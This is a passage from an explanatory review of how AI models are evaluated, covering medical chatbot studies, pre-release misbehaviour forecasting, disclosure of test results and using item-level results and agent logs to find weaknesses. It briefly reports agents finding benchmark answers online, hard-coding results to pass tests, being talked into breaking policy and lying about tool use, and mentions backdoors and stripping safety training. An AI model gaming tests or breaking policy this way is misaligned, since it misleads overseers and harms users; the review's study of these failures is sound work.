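All seven models did worse on patients than on the exam. Exam scores also did not predict which models did better on patients. The correlation between the two scores is about −0.06, although Alaa and colleagues describe it as modest. GPT-4's low score on patients is hard to interpret because the model often gave no answer.

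They also conclude that a right answer to a question is a poor predictor of success on the matching cases, because accuracy on those cases was little higher than accuracy on all cases. But "all cases" includes those same cases, so a fairer comparison is with the cases matched to questions that the model got wrong. The difference is then large for some models: 38% against 11% for Orpomed, and 45% against 9% for PMY MedLlama. For these models, the exam does seem to show which topics they know, though not which model is better with patients.

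Part of the gap probably comes from the format. MedQA is multiple-choice, and the models did worse when the researchers added more options. Exam questions also contain only the relevant facts, while real notes include many irrelevant details. The matching was rough, since two patients with the same diagnosis may have little else in common. Alaa and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration that validation is feasible, and propose that hospitals check public benchmarks against their own records and publish the results without sharing the records.

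### Members of the public using chatbots

A doctor's note contains what a doctor thought worth writing down, but patients describing their own symptoms have to decide what to mention and then what to do with the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Participants imagined themselves in medical scenarios that ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

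The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, most often a search engine or the website of the National Health Service. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and had GPT-4o play the part of patients consulting each model:

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
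|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using chatbots chose the right level of care about as often as the control group but were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

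Information was lost at two points. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, partly because people left out details. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete. People then had trouble picking out the good suggestions. Only 34.0% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, and people's final lists were barely better, at 38.7%. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

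Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 MedQA questions about the same medical conditions and found that the scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In several cases, models scored above 80% on the questions, while people using them succeeded less than 20% of the time.

The simulated patients were not much more informative. Their results for each scenario were weakly related to real people's choices of care and unrelated to the conditions people named. They also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. The actors in the triage example would be similarly limited, because they could show whether a chatbot asks about missing symptoms but not whether real patients follow its advice.

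Random assignment makes the groups alike except for chance, so the researchers can attribute the control group's advantage in naming conditions to the tools each group used. Studies that only compare scores across models can show that a test fails to predict an outcome, but usually not why. The experiment can't show how people behave when they are actually ill and frightened, and with only three models it can't establish whether exam scores rank models correctly for public use. It ran in 2024 with models that are now old, and only new experiments with people can show whether better models have closed the gap.

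### Predicting misbehaviour before release

A test can predict behaviour in use if it closely copies that use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI developed for its own models. The researchers took past ChatGPT conversations without identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use, and checked real conversations in the same way after the release.

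Across 60 comparisons from three releases, predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's tests with deliberately difficult prompts cover only categories of prohibited content, such as sexual material. In those categories, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the tests.

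The correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are thousands of times as common as others, and any forecast that gets roughly right which are common and which are rare will correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, where the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the results, the method was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

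The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web search tool as a calculator. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test's software and the real service, such as in how tools behaved. Using people's conversations with an older model caused less error, which partly answers the objection that one system's conversations can't be replayed to test another.

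GPT-5 Thinking judged both the predictions and the outcomes, so any kind of lie it overlooks would be missing from both, and the two would still agree. The study shows that the method can forecast what this judge will find, but people have to check the judge's accuracy separately.

The method also became less accurate when the conversations were less like current use. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replaced OpenAI's private data with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual rates and were typically wrong by a factor of about three. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents' work, which ordinary chats rarely involve, than for the rest.

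### When the outcome is a poor measure

Some studies test predictive validity against an outcome that is part of the test itself. *AI Psychometrics* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that four language models' questionnaire answers have predictive validity. The models answered questions about whether Amazon's product recommendations were useful and easy to understand, and whether they would buy from Amazon again. For GPT-4o, the answers about the recommendations explained 44.3% of the variance in the answers about buying. But both sets of answers came from the same questionnaire, and the models had bought nothing. Each prompt also contained the model's earlier answers, which would make its later answers more likely to be consistent with them. The result is evidence about how the answers relate to each other, and it can't show that they predict behaviour.

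Companies can collect satisfaction ratings cheaply from real users, but these ratings may not reflect how well a model performs. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), changes in people's ratings of a model had almost no relation to its measured performance, with standardised coefficients of −0.01 and 0.11 on two rating scales. They depended much more on whether the model had met people's expectations (0.47 and 0.50). A benchmark that predicted such ratings well could still be a poor guide to whether users will get correct answers.

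A test score may disagree with an outcome measure because either one is wrong, or agree with it because both have the same flaw. Using two outcome measures with different weaknesses makes it easier to detect these errors. For example, a health service could compare its chatbot's advice with doctors' verdicts and with later hospital records. The records would show emergencies that the doctors had missed, and the doctors could identify bad advice given to people who never went to hospital.

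## What developers and test makers disclose about results

Most of the studies described so far needed data that outsiders don't usually have, such as hospital records, private conversations or a model's answer to every question. Outsiders have to judge a test from what developers and test makers publish, which is often a single average score.

### Levels of disclosure

Suppose again that a model gets 410 of 500 maths problems right. If its developer publishes only the average of 82%, an outsider can't tell which kinds of problem it failed. Scores by subgroup might show that it solved 360 of the 400 arithmetic problems but only 50 of the 100 algebra problems, which matters to anyone who wants an algebra tutor. Other kinds of disclosure answer other questions:

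| Disclosure | What it shows about reliability | What it shows about validity |
|---|---|---|
| A single average | A rough margin of error, if the number of items is public | Whether models rank as they do on similar tests |
| Scores by subgroup | Whether a subgroup's score rests on too few items | Whether the model fails at one part of the concept |
| Settings and prompts | Whether a rerun gives the same score | Whether the test conditions resemble the intended use |
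| Item-level results (the answer and score for each item) | How precisely the test separates two models, and how well the items agree | Whether the scoring was right, and whether the items group as the concept predicts |
| Full outputs and agent logs | Whether software faults or a different judge would change the score | Whether the model succeeded in the intended way |
| The items themselves | Whether new wordings give similar results | Whether the items represent the concept and the answer key is correct |

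Developers need not go through these levels in order. They can publish only an average score on a benchmark whose items anyone can download. The hospital with the secret test could publish a score for every numbered item without revealing the items' text.

Item-level results also let outsiders compare two models question by question, the more precise method described earlier. With only the two published averages, outsiders may be unable to distinguish a small but real gap between the models from chance.

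### The call for item-level results

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science*, was an early call for this kind of reporting. It gives the example of a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. A breakdown showed that the program misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin but only 0.8% of men with lighter skin.

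One article recommends that researchers break down scores by features that may affect performance and build benchmarks that vary those features systematically. It also recommends that they release the result for every item, with information about the item. The article cites a finding that only 4% of papers in leading AI venues fully reported their results, but that figure comes from a 2018 study, before chatbots were widely used.

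Researchers may hold results back because conferences limit the length of papers, preparing the data takes work that earns little credit, and someone else might find a flaw or publish a follow-up first. Burnell and colleagues accept that privacy or practical constraints sometimes prevent release, but think researchers can release results in most cases. They cite HELM, whose makers released item-level results for the whole benchmark.

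Breakdowns can also mislead. If someone divides 1,000 items into 50 groups of 20, each group's score has a standard error of up to 11 points. Even if the groups don't really differ, two or three will probably look unusual at the usual 5% significance threshold. Burnell and colleagues advise choosing the important features in advance and adjusting for the number of comparisons.

### What companies disclose

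Companies that build leading models usually publish test scores, but often not enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 one-point indicators. The average was 40.69, and scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. To earn the points for reproducible tests, a company had to publish its code and prompts. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so outsiders could not rule out that high test scores came partly from memorization.

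The average in 2024 was 58, but the two figures are not directly comparable because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same and several became stricter. Fewer companies also prepared a report, with 14 of the 19 contacted doing so in 2024 and 7 of 23 in 2025. The researchers searched for public information on the other six companies they scored in 2025. Still, some of the decline is real. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

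None of the 100 indicators covers item-level results, so a company could get full marks without publishing any of its model's answers to test questions. Developers that release a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) aren't always open about other matters. They scored higher on average, but three of them, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, ranked in the bottom half, according to Stanford CRFM's summary of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

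Companies describe their safety tests in model reports, also called system cards. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025, which covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

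At least one report gave some or all of the required information for 16 of the 23 criteria that apply to individual tests. No report gave any for the other seven. No report included an example question or fully explained how the testers had tried to get the model's best performance. Each report also left out information that another included. The Gemini report fully or partly met at most 5 of the 19 applicable criteria for any one test, while the best-documented tests in the other two reports met 11 of 20 and 11 of 23.

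Readers can draw the wrong conclusion from a score reported without enough explanation. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a format with one correct option per question. When SecureBio, which made the test, later had both models identify every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have cited it, but a warning that the easier format might hide differences would have helped readers.

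### Gaps in 100,000 published results

Reed and colleagues read three reports closely, while Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, ran automated checks on about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. They found that 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed for a rerun. For ordinary tests, the check covers only the temperature and the maximum length of an answer, so a result can pass and still be impossible to reproduce.

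Developers disclosed less than outsiders did across the 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both. The developers' records contained none of these settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

These figures describe a database, so a setting can count as missing because nobody copied it from a paper's appendix. This problem is more serious for another headline figure, that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the recommended documentation, or three of 28 fields. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching documentation card for the software to draw on, so the median benchmark probably had no card, and the figure partly reflects how many cards the project had produced.

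Outsiders could seldom compare scores from different parties, because 98.2% of pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases (51.9%). Among all pairs with results from more than one party, the share was 7.2%. Neither figure allows for chance. If the erratic model described earlier, which has an even chance of solving each item, took a 100-item test twice, its two scores would differ by more than 5 points about 44% of the time.

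### Every Eval Ever

Other differences come from how people run the test. According to *GardenBench* (2026), Google reported 71.8% on MMLU for a Gemini model, while outside researchers reported 65.22%, although both included five worked examples in the prompt. The older model LLaMA 65B has MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 because testers used different harnesses, which are the programs that send items to a model and score its answers.

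*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format and public database that make such differences easier to trace. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched the project in February 2026 (EvalEval Coalition, *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*). Reuel and colleagues drew their results from this database.

Each record in the database covers one test run. It lists who ran the test, which model they used, how they accessed it and with what settings, and it defines each metric. An optional companion file holds item-level results, including an agent's messages and tool calls. Contributors can omit what they don't know, but readers can see what is missing. If two results conflict, as they do for LLaMA 65B, the database keeps both.

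Defining the metric matters because people use one name for several calculations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better:

perplexity = e^(total prediction loss ÷ number of units)

Some software calculates perplexity per token and some per word. On the same text, with the same total loss, Llama 2 7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. A reader who saw only these two numbers might think the second came from a much worse model.

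By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from sources that used 31 formats. Software automatically converts records from three widely used harnesses. Project leader Leshem Choshen says in IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* that once all the results are in one place, "the discrepancies will come to light". Batzner and colleagues found several discrepancies when they reran three models and compared the results item by item with the published ones.

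A common format can't recover information that nobody recorded. In 98% of the database's rows, the service that ran the model is unknown or missing. An average of 23% of records include the temperature, with each format weighted equally. The project also depends on voluntary contributions, and its coverage is best for text-based tests of single models.

### Publishing what a model answered

*Establishing Trustworthiness* suggests that the minimum basis for trust may be a published input-output history, a record of the prompts a model received and the answers it gave. The paper offers this as a cheaper alternative to controlled studies of how people use a model's answers. A doctor considering the triage chatbot, for instance, could search its test transcripts for headaches and read what it advised, without access to the chatbot. A full history is also harder to slant than a few examples the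 developer picked.

The proposal is supported by argument, not by an experiment with users. A history of test runs covers only the situations in the test, while a history of ordinary use would expose private conversations unless someone removed the personal details. Readers also need to know enough to recognise a bad answer, and a model update can make the history out of date. The history is therefore a good minimum for checking a developer's claims, but it doesn't show that the model deserves trust.

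*A benchmark for AI to build trust*, from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes a public benchmark that outsiders can audit. Full Fact puts the same questions to leading models every day and records the answers. It plans to publish the results in full, with a first report due in mid-October 2026. Its staff will assess the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. "Transparency" here means that a chatbot cites good sources and admits uncertainty, not that its developer discloses test results.

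Repeating the same questions daily works well for detecting unannounced changes by a provider. However, it doesn't widen the range of questions, and developers can easily tune models to a fixed set if it becomes public.

### The case against full disclosure

If a test's items are online, developers may include them in their training data, deliberately or not. Publishing full outputs can have the same effect, because the logs usually contain the questions. Liao and Wortman Vaughan (2023) point out in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* that it is hard for anyone to check for this contamination when the training data is so large and its contents are undisclosed.

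Developers can also tune a system to a public test without training on its items. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, a blog post by a researcher who helped run a public AI safety challenge, describes how entrants had an incentive to find loopholes that would raise their safety scores without building safer tools. The organisers revised the metric for the following year.

Publishing some results also carries security risks. Test questions about making a biological weapon may contain dangerous information, and a model's correct answers could be more dangerous still. Logs of successful jailbreaks would show other people how to repeat them.

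These are good reasons to withhold some items and outputs, but they don't explain most of the gaps in the surveys. Publishing the temperature or the number of items would not contaminate training data or help anyone make a weapon. Publishing scores for numbered items without their text would let outsiders calculate error bars and compare models.

### Private items, delayed release and auditors

Test makers can keep most items private and publish a sample. Reed and colleagues argue that even one example, with dangerous details removed, gives readers a much better idea of what a test involves. But one example does little to reveal faults. If 10% of the answers in a key are wrong, a single random item has a 10% chance of having a wrong answer, while a random sample of 50 has about a 99.5% chance of including at least one. The sample should be random because test makers may otherwise choose examples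 that show the test at its best.

Test makers can also publish retired items, as exam boards do with past papers. Outsiders can then inspect the old test, but not the one used for current scores. The test maker has to keep writing new items of similar difficulty, or scores from different years won't be comparable.

If material is too dangerous ever to publish, an independent auditor can inspect it and confirm what the test contains. STREAM accepts the auditor's statement in place of sensitive details, but outsiders must then rely on the auditor's competence and independence. Several developers already share information with government AI safety institutes. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure, which it says cannot by itself create the accountability that public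 disclosure makes possible.

### Whether fully open models are easier to trust

A few developers publish a model's weights, training data, code and documentation. In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) doubt that users can verify such a model for themselves the way they can verify open-source software.

Programmers can read a program's source code, compile it cheaply and check that the result matches the program they are running. Users can't check leading models this way, because training twice on the same data produces different weights, and few organisations could afford to retrain one. Users therefore can't confirm that the published weights came from the published data. They also can't inspect all the data for a backdoor, a hidden weakness that a few planted documents may be enough to create. Even if someone found a backdoor, it would be hard to prove that the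 developer had put it there.

| | What users can check | What they still have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | Its answers to their own prompts, including benchmark items | How the developer trained it, which version is answering and what updates change |
| Fully open model | Also the weights, the code and the data, including whether the data contains test items | That the weights came from the published data and code, and that the data hides no backdoor |
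| Open-source software | The code, and whether the program matches it | In practice, the build tools, other components and the quality of public review |

Technical methods may eventually let outsiders verify developers' claims about how a model was trained. Cryptographic proofs of training still require too much computation to be practical. One form of verifiable training works for models with about a billion parameters but is not yet efficient enough for leading models. Special hardware can certify how a small model was trained, but users then have to trust whoever vouches for the hardware.

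Openness can also help attackers. Anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its safety training, and there is no simple, robust way to patch a weakness once someone finds it. Zingg and colleagues conclude that no level of openness is always best for users.

This argument, which draws on a review of existing research, is strongest about where a model came from and does much less to weaken the case for publishing test results. An outsider who has the weights can rerun a benchmark on the same model that others have downloaded, however the developer produced it. Published training data can also reveal that the model was trained on test items, though failing to find them proves less, because the developer may have left something out. But good benchmark results can't rule out a backdoor, because the test items may not contain whatever triggers it.

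### Finding a flaw and fixing it

Disclosure helps readers find flaws in a model or a test, but it doesn't fix them. Errors in a public answer key keep distorting scores until someone corrects them. The Princeton researchers could drop 24 faulty airline tasks from τ-bench because others had documented the errors, but scores already calculated on the full set still include those tasks.

Someone also has to examine and understand what is published. Liao and Wortman Vaughan warn that information people can't interpret may give them a false sense of control, and that companies can use transparency to shift responsibility onto users. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) list accessibility as one of the three main problems with evaluation reports, along with reproducibility and accountability.

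In *LLM-FACETS*, Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) describe transparency as depending on both the information and its audience. A table of token probabilities may be clear to an engineer but useless to a compliance officer who has to certify that a model doesn't invent medical claims. Reuel and colleagues therefore present each record as a list of missing settings for researchers and as a plain statement for policymakers that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model.

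## How detailed results help developers find weaknesses

Developers also need more than an average score. To improve a model, they have to know which items it failed and why.

### From failed items to a fix

Suppose a developer is building software that reads doctors' notes and records whether a patient has a given symptom. The developer tests two models on 1,000 notes, 100 of which rule the symptom out with a negation, such as "no fever" or "denies chest pain". Both models average 85%, but the results differ by type of note:

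| | Correct on 100 notes with negation | Correct on 900 other notes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85 | 765 | 85% |
| Model B | 20 | 830 | 85% |

Model B gets 92% of the other notes right but only 20% of those with negation, so it would fill the hospital's records with symptoms that patients don't have. The difference is far too large to be chance. The developer could investigate it in five steps:

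1. Read the failed items. The developer checks the 80 failures against the notes and finds that the answer key is wrong for five of them, which leaves 75 real errors.
2. Form a hypothesis and look for alternatives. The model may answer "yes" whenever a note names the symptom. But if the notes with negation are also longer, length could be the cause.
3. Write new items that separate the explanations. "The patient has a fever" and "The patient has no fever" are equally short. If the model answers "yes" to both, length can't explain the error.
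4. Make a fix, such as training the model on more notes with negation. Before doing so, the developer sets aside some of the new items for the retest.
5. Test the old and new versions on items that played no part in the fix. These should include different wordings ("fever absent") and notes in which "no" doesn't rule out the symptom ("no change in the fever").

If the new version gets 95% of the "no fever" notes right but only 40% of the "fever absent" notes, it has learned that phrase but still can't handle negation in general. If it now fails on "no change in the fever", the fix has replaced one error with another.

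### CheckList

The split by type of note revealed model B's weakness because the benchmark happened to contain items that exposed it. Without such items, a subgroup score can look good even when the model has a weakness, as Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) found in *Beyond Accuracy*. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones. On benchmark sentences containing negation, BERT was 91.5% accurate and RoBERTa 93.9%. On simple new sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%. When a neutral phrase separated the negation from the word it applied to, BERT failed 74.0% of the time and RoBERTa 30.2%.

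The researchers found these faults with CheckList, a method borrowed from software testing. It gives testers a list of skills, such as handling negation, names and the order of events, and suggests three kinds of test for each:

- Minimum functionality tests use simple examples with known answers.
- Invariance tests change something that shouldn't matter, such as the name of a city, and check that the answer stays the same.
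- Directional tests make a change with a predictable effect. Adding an insult to a review, for example, should not make the model rate it as more positive.

The invariance and directional tests don't need an answer key, so testers can run them on ordinary text that nobody has labelled.

In a user study, 18 people with experience in language processing spent two hours testing a version of BERT that judged whether two questions meant the same thing. Six received no guidance, six received the list of skills, and six received the list plus a tool that generates many examples from a sentence template. These are the averages per person:

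| | No guidance | List of skills | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Skills covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth investigating | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came with the list of skills. The templates produced far more examples but added only 0.7 bugs per person, which is small compared with the differences between people in the same group. Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found, but someone who had written none of the tests rated the bugs again and reached nearly identical totals.

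Ribeiro and colleagues also spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial program that detects positive and negative opinions. The team already tested the program on public and internal benchmarks, including one for negation. Using CheckList, the team proposed about 30 tests and had time to build about 20. They found many bugs they hadn't known about, though the article gives no count, and planned to fix them in the next version.

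This is good evidence that structured testing helps people find bugs, at least in the simpler models of 2020. Neither study continued until the bugs were fixed, so neither can show that the models improved.

### Automatic weakness profiles

Newer software searches a developer's existing results for weak areas. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that starts with a model's score on every item. A language model writes a short description of the skill each item requires, and the program sorts similar descriptions into a tree, with broad skills at the top and narrow ones below. On MATH, a set of competition problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was 75.1% accurate at counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% accurate at using trigonometry to analyse geometric figures.

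The program flags a branch if the model's accuracy on it is significantly below a threshold the user chooses and the model is also weak on every sizeable sub-branch. If a model does badly at algebra overall but well at basic operations, the program checks the sub-branches and might report abstract algebra instead.

To check EvalTree's diagnoses, Zeng and colleagues simulated the results of an imaginary model with ten known weaknesses. EvalTree usually matched these weaknesses more closely than two older methods did. It also found narrower weaknesses, such as difficulty with problems that require Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients.

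The researchers then tested whether acting on a profile improves a real model. They gave Llama 3.1 8B extra training on the same number of synthetic mathematics problems in each condition. In one condition, the problems covered the benchmark's subject in general. In each of the others, they targeted the weaknesses that one of the three methods had found. On 1,000 held-out MATH problems, training based on EvalTree's profile raised accuracy 2.5 times as much as training on general problems. It also raised accuracy more than training based on the other two profiles, and EvalTree did best again in a similar experiment with a programming model.

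This is stronger evidence than the CheckList studies because it covers every step from item-level results to a retest. But problems about specific weaknesses may also be more varied than problems about mathematics in general, and that variety could itself help. A comparison group trained on randomly chosen specific topics would have separated the effect of variety from the effect of targeting weaknesses. The other profiles also named specific topics but helped less, which suggests that choosing the right topics matters. The retest used problems from the same benchmark as the profile, so the result doesn't show that the model improved at mathematics outside that benchmark.

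Less evidence supports similar claims about other tools. For example, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) say in *TRUSTVIS* that their charts of unsafe answers by category help developers choose what to improve, but they report no experiment with developers.

### What agent logs reveal

A list of passed and failed items may be enough for a model that answers short questions. But an agent can take hundreds of steps, so developers often need its log, which records its messages, tool calls and the responses it received.

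In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts in total. They then searched the logs with Docent, a program that uses language models to find behaviours that match a description, and checked a sample of its findings by hand.

Some successes came from shortcuts. On AssistantBench, which tests web research, the researchers found eight cases in which an agent had found the benchmark's answers online. On two scientific benchmarks, agents sometimes wrote a plausible result directly into their code to pass the tests. These attempts score too high, because the same shortcuts won't work when a user asks a new question.

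The logs also showed different kinds of failure. In flight-booking tasks, agents sometimes paid with the wrong credit card. A web benchmark gives zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's card number, but a company would much prefer the agent that declines.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, show how logs can reveal differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 airline tasks from τ-bench, a simulated customer pushes for something that company policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo were about equally likely to succeed in all five attempts at a task, but customers were roughly four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy. A developer could train the agent to resist pressure or require a person to approve refunds.

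Kirgis and colleagues argue that an agent's route to success matters as well as the outcome. A benchmark is meant to predict what the agent will do elsewhere, they say, and the route helps show whether it would still succeed if the task or the software changed. They accept that language models make mistakes when reading logs, but argue that spotting one described behaviour is easier than doing the whole task. They advise testing the model's labels against human judgements on logs that nobody used to write the instructions.

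The amount of checking depends on the purpose. If a developer is looking for cases of deleted databases, a person can review every alarm, so the search should be broad enough to miss as few as possible. If the developer wants to estimate how often a habit leads to failure, false alarms matter as much as missed cases.

Developers can use logs to identify possible causes of an agent's success or failure, but not to prove them. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that checked their work were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. However, easy tasks may also be easier to check, so a developer would need an experiment to find out whether telling agents to check more would raise their scores.

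### The τ-bench corrections

Logs and item-level results can also help developers find errors in the test itself. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied which steps cause agents to fail on τ-bench and other benchmarks, and found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. Some had incorrect answer keys or ambiguous descriptions. According to the reliability tracker's *Benchmark* page for the corrected set, others required actions that were impossible because they involved dates in the past.

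*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* compares results on all 50 tasks with results on the 26 sound ones. Accuracy rose significantly for every agent, and predictability and safety improved for almost all of them. Calibration improved most clearly, because the faulty tasks had penalised agents for being confident in correct answers.

Suppose an agent solves 80% of the 26 sound tasks and always states 80% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated on those tasks. If the faulty tasks always count as failures, its accuracy on all 50 tasks is 0.8 × 26/50, or 41.6%, and it looks overconfident by about 38 points.

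Removing the faulty tasks did not reliably improve consistency or robustness scores, probably because of how they are calculated. Repeated failure counts as consistency, so removing a faulty task that an agent failed in all five runs can lower its average consistency. The robustness ratio may not change at all. If rewording the instructions reduces accuracy on the sound tasks from 80% to 72%, the ratio is 0.9. With the faulty tasks included, accuracy falls from 41.6% to 37.4%, and the ratio is still 0.9.

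Kirgis and colleagues found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks by reading logs, and learned only afterwards that Cuadron and colleagues had already reported many of them. Nine tasks had answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the 13 agents' average chance of succeeding on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

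The rate nearly doubled mostly because the agents had almost never succeeded five times on the half of the tasks that were removed. A rate of 20.8% on 50 tasks is equivalent to 10.4 tasks, and 40.0% on 25 tasks is equivalent to 10. Whether the higher figure is fairer depends on whether the removed tasks were faulty or just hard. Two teams found many of the same errors, which is good evidence that the tasks were faulty.

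A corrected benchmark can still be biased, depending on how people searched for errors. Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that agents almost always failed, which efficiently finds errors that lower scores but can miss errors that raise them. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected test of questions about long documents, has a similar limitation. Its corrections came from questions that one system had answered confidently but got no credit for, so the overall error rate is unknown.

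A random sample avoids this problem. *SALUS* (2026) describes a manual check of 200 randomly chosen tasks from BIRD, a test of turning questions into database queries. The check found errors in 68 of them (34%, with a margin of error of about 7 points). BIRD's makers had changed 21 of the 68 in their November 2025 update and left the other 47 as they were.

### Telling a weak model from a weak test

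The same pattern of failures can come from the model or from the test, and developers waste effort if they train a model to fit a faulty test. These are some common cases:

| Pattern | If the model is at fault | If the test is at fault | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly every model fails an item | The task is hard | The key is wrong or the task is impossible | Have an expert solve it without seeing the key |
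| An agent stops after a tool error | It can't recover from errors | The tool never worked | Repair the tool and rerun the task |
| An agent gets zero with no obvious mistake | It left the task unfinished | The scoring program didn't run | Count the runs that the program scored |
| A cautious model gets low ratings | It refuses harmless requests | Raters reward harmful answers | Read the requests and the refusals |

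An item is also suspect if more capable models fail it more often than weaker ones. Kirgis and colleagues used this pattern to choose tasks for inspection.

On three of the benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues examined, agents met at least one obstacle in their environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in about 40% of failed tasks. Some of these agents might have failed anyway, so the developer needs to rerun the task to check whether the obstacle caused the failure.

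The example of the cautious model comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. When Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to the votes, GPT-4 ranked well below some much weaker models on a group of sensitive requests. Many of the requests asked for toxic content, and voters tended to prefer models that supplied it. A developer who treated GPT-4's low rank as a weakness might train it to be less safe.

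### False patterns and false fixes

Models often score low on small groups of items by chance, so a useless fix can appear to work. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 85% on each of 20 skills, and each skill is tested with 25 items. The lowest of the 20 scores will be about 71% on average. If the developer trains the model on that skill and tests it on 25 new items, the expected score is 85% even if the training did nothing, which would look like a gain of 14 points. Testing the old version on the same new items would reveal the mistake, because its expected score is also 85%.

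Automatic profiles make this problem worse by testing many groups, and EvalTree does not correct for the number of tests. Zeng and colleagues suggest allowing for this when choosing the threshold, but it is safer to treat each flagged branch as a hypothesis and check it on new items.

A real weakness can also seem to disappear if the developer trains the model on the failed items and it memorises the answers. The retest therefore needs items that the developer has not used for training or for choosing between fixes. A held-out set that is reused over several rounds of fixes stops being a fair test, because the developer has kept the versions that happened to do well on it.

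### Whether transparency makes the difference

More testing finds more faults whether or not anyone publishes the results. The CheckList study can't isolate the effect of transparency, because all 18 participants had the same access to the model and its data. The EvalTree experiment shows that results for each test item are useful to developers, but developers have these results for their own models even when they publish only an average.

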